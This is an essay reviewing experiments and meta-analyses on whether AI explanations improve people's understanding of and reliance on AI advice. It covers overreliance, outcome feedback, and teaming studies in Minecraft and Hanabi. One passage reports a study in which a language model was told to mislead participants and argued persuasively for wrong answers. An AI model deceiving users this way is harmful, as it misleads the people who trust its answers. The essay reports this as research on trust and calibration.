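As Cappelen and Dever pointed out, a machine may rely on concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people such concepts. AlphaZero is a chess program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves.

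The researchers looked for concepts by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. Let z⁺ be the network's internal activity at some point in the preferred line and z⁻ its activity at the same point in a worse one. A concept is a list of numbers v for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, meaning that the concept is at least as strong in the preferred line. (For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.) From the lists that meet this condition, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, to leave out irrelevant information.

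They then kept only concepts that another AI system could learn from examples and that contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn and keep attacking. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

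Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve positions of this kind, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried more positions. They found AlphaZero's moves more often in the later positions, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. They learned the concepts from examples, without definitions. Schut and colleagues say the concepts are difficult even to name without oversimplifying them.

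This is some of the best evidence that people can learn to think about a problem as a machine does. But there were only four players, and practice alone could explain some of their improvement. They were also among the people best able to learn new chess ideas, and an ordinary player might have learned nothing from the same examples. It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned about AlphaZero or just about chess. AlphaZero's moves are nearly always good, so a grandmaster who gets better at finding good moves will also get better at predicting AlphaZero. Hase and Bansal removed this ambiguity by including many cases in which the model was wrong. That would be nearly impossible with AlphaZero, because it plays better than anyone who could check its moves.

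### What a correct prediction leaves open

People can predict a system without knowing its reasons, as in Zerilli's example of running an exact copy. The workers who learned that the photograph program usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" could predict that answer without knowing the reason for it. Their predictions would be wrong if the program's developers retrained it to answer differently, but someone who knew why it answered "no" might have foreseen the change.

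The tests are also brief. Participants spent five to eight minutes on the heat-map experiments, while a loan officer's colleagues may have worked with him for years. In most tests, participants pick one answer from a short list, so the tests don't measure whether people could correct the system or work with it.

Predicting a system also differs from knowing when it is wrong. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) separates three things a person might know: the right answer f(x), the model's answer g(x), and whether the two differ. Explanations usually come from the model alone, so people can learn about g from them but get no independent information about f. Chen and colleagues prove that such explanations cannot help people spot the model's mistakes unless they already know something about the task.

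For example, people who know that a network relies on snow to identify wolves still need to know what a husky looks like to see that it has mistaken one for a wolf. A loan officer may learn to predict that a network will refuse people with irregular incomes, but needs to know something about lending to tell which of them would have repaid. Participants agreed with a model's answers more often when Chen and colleagues gave them a task in which they could not use their prior knowledge.

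## Experiments on how explanations change decisions

A loan officer who can predict which applicants a network will refuse still has to decide whether to accept each refusal. Many experiments therefore measure people's decisions instead of their predictions. They test whether people can notice when a network is wrong and judge the reasons for its decisions, as they can with a colleague they understand.

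### Good advice and bad advice

In the standard experiment, some people make a series of decisions alone, others get advice from an AI system, and others get the same advice with an explanation. The researchers know the right answers, so they can separately measure how often people follow wrong advice (overreliance) and how often they reject correct advice (underreliance).

Suppose a loan officer has to say whether each of 100 past borrowers repaid, and a network gives the right answer for 80 of them.

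| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 80 | 64 | 70 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Total agreement with the network | 72 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 12 = 76 | 70 + 6 = 76 |

The explanations led the officer to agree with the network 12 more times, six when it was right and six when it was wrong, so his accuracy stayed the same. His overreliance rose from 40% to 70%, and he became worse at telling good advice from bad. The bank would have made 80 correct decisions by following the network alone, more than it made with him.

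Higher accuracy can be misleading too. If the explanations had persuaded the officer to accept everything, his accuracy would have risen from 76% to 80% because he had stopped using his own judgement. A stricter test is whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Researchers call this synergy or complementary performance.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment that shows why it matters to test an AI system's advice without the explanation. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with the system's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the heat map was added. The prediction clearly helped, but the further rise with the heat map was not statistically significant. Someone comparing only the first and last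 figures would have credited the heat map with the whole gain.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier studies had mostly used AI systems that were much better than the people they advised. In one of those studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI system that explained its answers. The system alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people could have done even better by copying its answers.

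Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, to leave more room for the two together to outperform either alone. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone who got advice saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

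On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. Together they got 89% when people saw the AI's confidence, and 88% when people also saw which words had most influenced its answer. People and the AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly increase that gain on any task. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

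The book reviews were an exception, since explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less. The researchers also tried explaining the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with its doubtful answers but did not become more accurate overall. When asked how they used the AI, 17 people said they checked its reasoning against the explanation, and 29 said they used the explanation to skim the text faster.

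If people don't look closely at explanations, it might help to make them think first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed a method from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste.

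For some meals, the AI overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. People could have noticed that this ingredient was missing from the list. Without any AI, they picked the right ingredient for these meals 49% of the time. When they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away, they picked it only 8% of the time.

Cognitive forcing took three forms. People had to decide before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Across the three forms, overreliance in choosing the ingredient fell from 64% to 48%, and people picked the right ingredient for 27% of the meals the AI had got wrong. People with no AI still did much better on those meals. Forcing made no difference to accuracy over all the meals, presumably because people also rejected more good advice. People who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, and those who enjoy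 hard thinking benefited most from forcing. The experiment does not show that the explanations caused the overreliance, because nobody saw suggestions without explanations.

Experts are not necessarily better protected against wrong AI predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), the clinicians saw six AI diagnoses, with or without explanations. Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2023) reports that a standard model's predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the harm.

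These explanations revealed that the biased model was using irrelevant features. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had done better without the AI, so they could have returned to that level by ignoring it. Jabbour thinks explanations need to tell clinicians, in a way they can understand, why a model made a decision. A heat map over a bone may not make a busy doctor think that the model has treated a sign of age as a sign of disease.

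### The cost of checking

Some researchers blamed these failures on laziness or misplaced trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right.

Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and a correct answer is worth £1. Someone who always accepts its answers loses 20p per question on average, so a check that catches and corrects every mistake is worth up to 20p of effort. If solving the problem takes 5p of effort, people will solve it themselves with or without an explanation. If it takes 50p, they will accept the AI's answer. An explanation that lets them check the answer to a hard problem with 10p of effort makes checking worthwhile, but one that takes 50p of effort to follow won't change their decision. Vasconcelos and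 colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as solving the problem.

One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the path.

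In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Without the path, they accepted more of the AI's wrong answers on the medium mazes than on the smallest ones. Showing the path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but made no clear difference on the other two sizes, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. In later experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. A drawn path took less effort to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right", and some versions made it easier to see where the path hit a wall. Overreliance also fell when people could earn more for correct answers.

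These results are good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice, and that explanations can reduce it without forcing. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can see when a line goes through a wall, whereas nobody can see from a loan application whether the applicant will repay.

The drawn path was also evidence for the AI's answer, much like the justifications that some philosophers prefer to transparency, and did not show how the AI had found it. People can therefore make better decisions with a machine without understanding it any better. Conversely, a list of forty attributions might describe the machine correctly and still be too much work to check.

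### What people need to bring to the task

Making a model's answer easy to check helps only people who can recognize a mistake. Chen and colleagues proved that explanations alone cannot reveal a model's mistakes in what they call discovery tasks, where people don't already know the right answers. It follows that people and machines cannot achieve synergy on these tasks unless the people bring some intuitions about them.

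The proof assumes that the model's answer is the best one it can give, so an explanation drawn from the model contains no information that would improve that answer. A person who knows nothing about the task can therefore do no better than follow the model every time. If the model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, each time the person overrules it at random, the chance of being right falls from 80% to 20%.

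Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts news stories by topic but knows no human language. A highlight on the word "basketball" could teach the alien that the model connects this string of symbols with sport, but it would not help the alien tell whether a particular story was really about sport.

People's ideas about which facts matter, and how, help them use explanations. They may distrust a prediction that someone will reoffend if it relies on race or treats more education as a sign of higher risk. But these intuitions can be wrong. One model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a hotel review was fake. The fake reviews in its data were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to name a particular street or neighbourhood. Someone who rejected the model's answers because the word seemed irrelevant would have been mistaken.

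The proof does not cover explanations that include extra information about the model's record, such as the fact that it is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important factor. The proof also does not show whether people will use the knowledge they have. The clinicians had plenty of relevant knowledge and still followed the biased model.

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that kept some people from using their prior knowledge, though they acknowledge that it does not directly test the proof. The 242 participants used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. Participants who saw the labels "age" and "education" agreed with the model 54% of the time, while those who saw only "feature A" and "feature B" agreed 71% of the time. Among people who thought education mattered more than age, agreement with the same predictions was 91% when the explanation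 highlighted education and 84% when it highlighted age. An explanation can therefore increase agreement by matching what people already believe. The predictions and explanations were invented for the experiment, so the results can't show whether this agreement made people more accurate.

### Explanations from language models

Language models can write explanations that are much easier to read than a list of attributions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations help people spot wrong answers. In the paper, "explanation" means details that support an answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. (This team is not the one that proposed agentic interpretability.)

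In one experiment, 308 people answered yes-or-no questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had got right. Each person saw eight answers from an imaginary model called Theta, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
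|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with the model's answers, both right and wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as statistically significant. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so people could use them to check the answers, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they did not, though people who choose to click may also be more careful.

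Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. A contradiction like this is easy to check because both numbers are on the page, yet most people still accepted the answer. This finding is less certain than the others because the contradictions occurred in only three questions and the researchers did not plant them.

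A more persuasive explanation does not necessarily increase reliance further. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. All participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

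The type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, although Marusich and colleagues had expected accuracy to fall as explanations became more persuasive. People followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance any further. In a comparison the researchers had not planned in advance, much of the extra agreement seemed to be with wrong predictions. This fits the idea that people had little to check. The explanations used facts that participants already had in the table, and participants could not work out from those facts whether a particular student had passed.

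The best result for written explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which found that the same kind of help can work on one task but not on another. In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in which they had to infer the missing picture from a pattern. They worked alone at first, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence stayed level after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

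In the second experiment, 80 students got the AI's help in one of four forms, with 20 students for each, and another 20 worked alone. Each student who got help saw six right answers and four wrong ones, so each of the four groups had 80 mistakes to correct. Students who read explanations by a language model corrected 13 of them (16.2%), while those who saw the probability the AI gave to each option corrected 30 (37.5%). However, the differences between the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). These two groups also got their advice from different models, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

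The third experiment used LSAT questions and had the opposite result:

| Help with LSAT questions | Right answers followed | Mistakes corrected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

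The language model's explanations helped people both follow good advice and correct bad advice, so they did more than make the advice more persuasive. This group scored 72.5% on the chosen questions, while the model scored 60%. Synergy would also require the group to outscore students working alone, which the experiment did not test.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the task matters. A reader can compare a written argument with a written logic question step by step, but has to turn a written account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The LSAT probabilities also helped little, because the model was often very confident when it was wrong. Their explanation is plausible, but the two tasks also differed in the models and the quality of the explanations. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had also found no significant benefit from them. Each group had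 20 students, so the finding that the language model's explanations helped needs to be replicated. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected mistakes, so at least one is probably a copying error.

### When an explanation can be checked

The results are fairly consistent with the idea that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check, and otherwise mostly give people a reason to agree. A path through a maze can show a mistake at a glance, and a written argument may do the same for a logic question, but a story about why a student will probably pass cannot. The biased diagnoses fit this idea less well, because the explanations did contain evidence of the mistake. People may not have recognised what that evidence meant.

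The same explanation can make some mistakes easy to catch and leave others hidden. Suppose a network refuses a loan, and the explanation is that the applicant has debts of £30,000. The loan officer can check the file, find that the applicant owes £3,000, and quickly overrule the refusal. If the figure is correct, the officer still has to judge whether someone with those debts will repay. The explanation doesn't make that judgement easier, and may only make the refusal sound more reasonable.

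Better models could make this problem worse in one respect. If a model is wrong one time in a hundred instead of one time in five, checking its answer is worth only a twentieth as much effort. People would have less reason to check and would probably miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes, though they would still make fewer mistakes overall. For decisions that could do great harm, a check may be worth the effort even if mistakes are rare.

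These effects are not unique to machines. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which people's explanations also led listeners to agree even when the explanations were wrong, and the photocopier experiment suggests that a reason can work even if it contains little information. But someone who doubts a colleague can ask another question, while participants in most of these experiments had to decide after one explanation.

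Explanations may also make people less likely to ask questions. Kim and colleagues let participants write a follow-up question for Theta, although it would not reply. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% wrote one if the answer had no explanation, compared with 27.6% if it had one. In conversation, people often discover misunderstandings by asking such questions. In the same team's interviews, nine of the 16 participants mistakenly took ChatGPT's supporting details to be at least partly an account of how it had reached its answer.

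## What the pooled results of many studies show

Experiments on explained advice disagree with one another, and many are too small to settle much alone. A meta-analysis combines them. Because one study may count correct diagnoses and another the error in predicted house prices, researchers first convert every result to a common scale, often Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' average scores, SD is the standard deviation (how widely individuals' scores vary), and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences. Suppose loan officers who see explanations judge 78% of cases correctly and officers who don't see them judge 76% correctly, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then g is just under 0.2, which means the average officer with explanations does better than about 58% of officers without them. By convention,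 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The researchers then average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The 95% interval shows how uncertain the average is. If the interval includes zero, there may be no average effect.

### What explanations add to advice

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) published the first meta-analysis of this kind, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, but found only nine suitable articles. Haag (2026) found 27 for *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Haag compared explained advice with no help across 4,589 participants, and with unexplained advice across 7,706.

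| Comparison | Meta-analysis | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Explained advice against no help | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, explanations would add less than one point by Haag's estimate. The two analyses share some articles, so their results aren't independent confirmation of each other. They also classify displays of the AI's confidence differently. Schemmer and colleagues sometimes count such a display as an explanation, while Haag allows it as part of unexplained advice.

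A small average could hide large effects in both directions. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in another study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so a bank that added explanations to its system could not assume they would help, or even that they would be harmless. In Haag's larger collection, five unusual results accounted for most of the variation, and removing them barely changed the average.

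Haag also rated each study's risk of bias. A study could get a worse rating if, for example, the researchers did not say how they had assigned people to groups, or if they dropped eligible participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. The 0.28 is a rough figure because only four of the 33 studies had a high risk. Without those four, the average fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The low-risk studies deserve the most weight, and their result is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

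The type of explanation made no significant difference either. Feature attributions added 0.11, similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Counterfactuals suit the contrastive questions that Miller found people ask, but participants in these experiments mostly had to decide whether an answer was right. A refused loan applicant might want to know what income would have changed the network's decision, but that is of little use to someone judging whether a past borrower repaid. Haag likewise suggests that an explanation's usefulness depends on how well it fits the task.

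### When people and machines do better together

People who do better with a machine's advice than without it may still do worse than the machine alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found 74 papers with 370 usable results from experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

On average, people working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations made no significant difference to the second comparison.

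What did matter was who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
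|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits the proof by Chen and colleagues that explanations can't reveal a model's mistakes to someone who knows nothing about the task. The suggestion also implies that synergy may have become rarer, because AI systems have overtaken people at many more tasks since the search for papers ended in June 2023.

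### Learning from how things turn out

A loan officer's colleagues learn how far to trust him partly by seeing which of his borrowers repay. Most participants in these experiments never found out whether the AI had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this lack of feedback explains much of the disappointing result. For each of the 370 results, they recorded whether participants had received outcome feedback, usually the right answer after each decision. Only 10 of the 74 studies had given any.

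| Synergy (g, with 95% interval) | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback made no detectable difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

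For example, suppose a network often refuses applicants because of irregular income, and a loan officer later learns that many of them repaid loans from other lenders. If he knows the reason for each refusal, he can see that the mistakes share a cause and overrule the next refusal of that kind. Without the reasons, he would know only that the network is sometimes wrong. He also needs the outcomes, because the reasons sound sensible and he could not otherwise find out that they are bad.

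The evidence for this is thin. Only 24 of the 370 results come from experiments with both explanations and feedback, and the interval for them includes zero. An earlier version of the paper, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), lists at most five publications that combined the two. One is the study by Bansal and colleagues, in which the AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. Similar accuracy makes synergy easier to achieve, and explanations did not significantly increase synergy in that study. So at least some of the synergy in this group probably has little to do with explanations.

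None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues tried to account for this by including other features of the studies in their analysis. The direction of the effects stayed the same, but they still describe the results as correlational and call for experiments. They also point out that their estimates may be too low, because most studies report an average over all trials, including early ones before participants had a chance to learn.

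The negative result for explanations without feedback is more secure, because its interval excludes zero. But it doesn't show that the explanations caused the shortfall, because the combination also tended to do worse than the better partner in studies with neither explanations nor feedback, though that result is less clear.

### Experiments that varied feedback

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, had already run the kind of experiment that Berger and colleagues want. They asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. People made each prediction first on their own and then again after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers randomly assigned them to see a chart of the facts that had influenced the AI, to learn the real outcome after each couple, both,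 or neither.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first prediction − final prediction) / (first prediction − AI's prediction)

If a person first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 80% and the person settles on 60%, the weight given to the AI's advice is (40 − 60) / (40 − 80) = 0.5. Feedback raised this weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while explanations had no reliable effect. Feedback made predictions slightly more accurate in one experiment and had no clear effect on accuracy in the other. Combining feedback with explanations brought no extra benefit, contrary to what one would expect from the analysis by Berger and colleagues.

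One reason may be that feedback also made people overreact. The share of predictions that went further than the AI's rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from the AI's rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People tended to go against the AI after its advice had made an earlier prediction worse. With only a dozen couples to learn from, they could easily mistake bad luck for bad advice, since romantic interest depends on much that a chart can't show. Berger and colleagues themselves warn that people learn little from noisy feedback. The results of Ahn and colleagues therefore weaken the case for combining feedback with explanations, but the combination could still work over a longer period or on a more predictable task.

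*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect of feedback. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for one of two answers. The model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation accepted the reliable model's answers 67% of the time and the unreliable model's 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were no better at resisting the model that was always wrong.

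These participants could question the model for up to five minutes, which people in most earlier experiments could not do. Colleagues can discover misunderstandings by talking, but here conversation did not reveal that the model was arguing fluently for wrong answers.

It is less clear that feedback helped people understand the model. A good record increased reliance about as much when the model only stated an answer as when it argued for one, so people may have learned only whether to follow it. In the first experiment, the researchers told the unreliable model to mislead people. Those who had talked to it knew that it was often wrong, but thought honest error about as likely as an instruction to mislead them (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). People usually want to know whether a colleague is careless or dishonest, because the two call for different precautions.

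### What the pooled studies leave out

According to the earlier version by Berger and colleagues, all 370 results come from artificial settings rather than routine work, and 332 come from experiments that lasted a single session. Participants typically made about 30 decisions, and most were probably new to the work. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice only when they should, and 20 of them used novices. A loan officer's colleagues have had time to get to know both the officer and the job, but most of these participants had not, so the experiments can't show what people would understand about a machine after working with it for a year.

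The tasks are narrow too. About 85% of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected come from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. Haag included only such tasks, as did Schemmer and colleagues. When people created something, such as a text or an image, they and the AI tended to do better together than either alone (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. Haag also left out experiments in which people predicted a model's output. The pooled figures therefore mainly show whether people can tell good advice from bad, and show little about whether they can predict a machine, judge its reasons or coordinate with it.

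Few of the pooled studies involved language models, which became widely used only towards the end of the period Vaccaro and colleagues covered. Later experiments with language models have had mixed results for accuracy. Marusich and colleagues also found that people took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive.

Most explanation methods could not be included in a meta-analysis, because nobody has tested them on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested a test with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included one.

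The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss papers that described their experiments only in the main text. Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which had tested with users. The two figures are hard to compare because that survey covered a more select group, but by either count most papers reported no tests with users.

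Some of the tests that were run were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable or had them compare it with an obviously worse one.

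## Experiments with people and machines working as a team

In most of the pooled experiments, people only had to accept or reject a machine's answer. Teammates each do part of the work, so they have to anticipate one another and fix misunderstandings as they go. According to the review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), decades of research on human teams have linked better performance to shared mental models, which are overlapping ideas about the task, the equipment, the members and their roles. This may not hold for teams that include machines. Understanding a machine partner better might help people get more done with it, or only make them like it more.

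### Reading explanations while building a house

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) studied people who had to cooperate with an unfamiliar robot in the video game Minecraft. Each pair had to complete a four-level house of 89 pieces as quickly as possible. The robot could gather materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build. The two exchanged materials through a chest. The person could see the game from the robot's viewpoint but could not send the robot messages.

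Two small decision trees controlled the robot. One guessed what the person was doing, and the other used this guess to choose the robot's next action. Paleja and colleagues ran two experiments in which every participant went through three versions in random order. One version gave no explanation, one gave a short phrase stating what the trees had concluded, and one showed the trees themselves with the current path highlighted. The researchers had written the trees by hand, so these explanations were certain to be faithful.

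In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand how the robot made decisions, but only the full trees clearly helped them predict what it would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house with the robot. They had first built it alone, and the researchers used their times to divide them into 17 experts and 13 novices. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with the trees or no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without them, and longer when the screen showed both trees than when it showed only the one that determined the robot's actions.

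So the explanation that was best for prediction did not make anyone faster. People in the first experiment only had to watch and read, while those in the second had to take their attention off the house to read. Paleja and colleagues think this distraction hurt experts more than the explanation helped them, because the robot was cooperative by design and probably already did what they expected. That seems likely, but the researchers inferred the effect of the distraction from building times and did not measure it directly. The groups were also small, and the researchers divided people into experts and novices only after noticing two clusters in their times.

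Both novices and experts thought the robot with the decision trees was more intelligent than the one without explanations, and they felt closer to it. They believed they were working with three different robots, but all three had the same program. The trees therefore improved people's opinion of the robot, but not its behaviour or the team's speed.

### Hanabi with human and machine partners

In the card game Hanabi, players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to build five coloured piles in order from 1 to 5, for up to 25 points. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. A partner who learns that a card is red still doesn't know whether to play it or keep it, and has to work out why the player gave the hint at that moment.

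In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two programs, without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed rules that a programmer had written. Other-Play had learned the game on its own through a method meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. Both programs are old now, but the experiment is still a clear case where performance did not match how well people felt they understood the program.

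Scores with the two programs did not differ significantly. Yet people said they trusted SmartBot more, understood it better, and felt better understood by it. Experienced players judged Other-Play much more harshly than novices did. Three players scored 24 with Other-Play and still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One player complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some players found Other-Play undemanding, but often only because they had given up trying to cooperate with it.

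Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves can develop conventions that nobody else knows. For example, some versions of Other-Play use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. Siu and colleagues cite an earlier program that averaged 24 points with a copy of itself but 9.2 with people. A lack of shared understanding can therefore greatly lower a team's score, although it produced no measurable difference between SmartBot and Other-Play.

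*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a larger Hanabi experiment with 241 people, also found that game scores did not predict well which partners people liked. Measures of the program's behaviour, such as how varied its actions were, predicted this better.

These experiments don't show how a machine compares with a human partner. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17 points, while people playing with the best rule-based programs averaged 15. But the two averages come from different players in different settings, so the gap may not be due to the partners.

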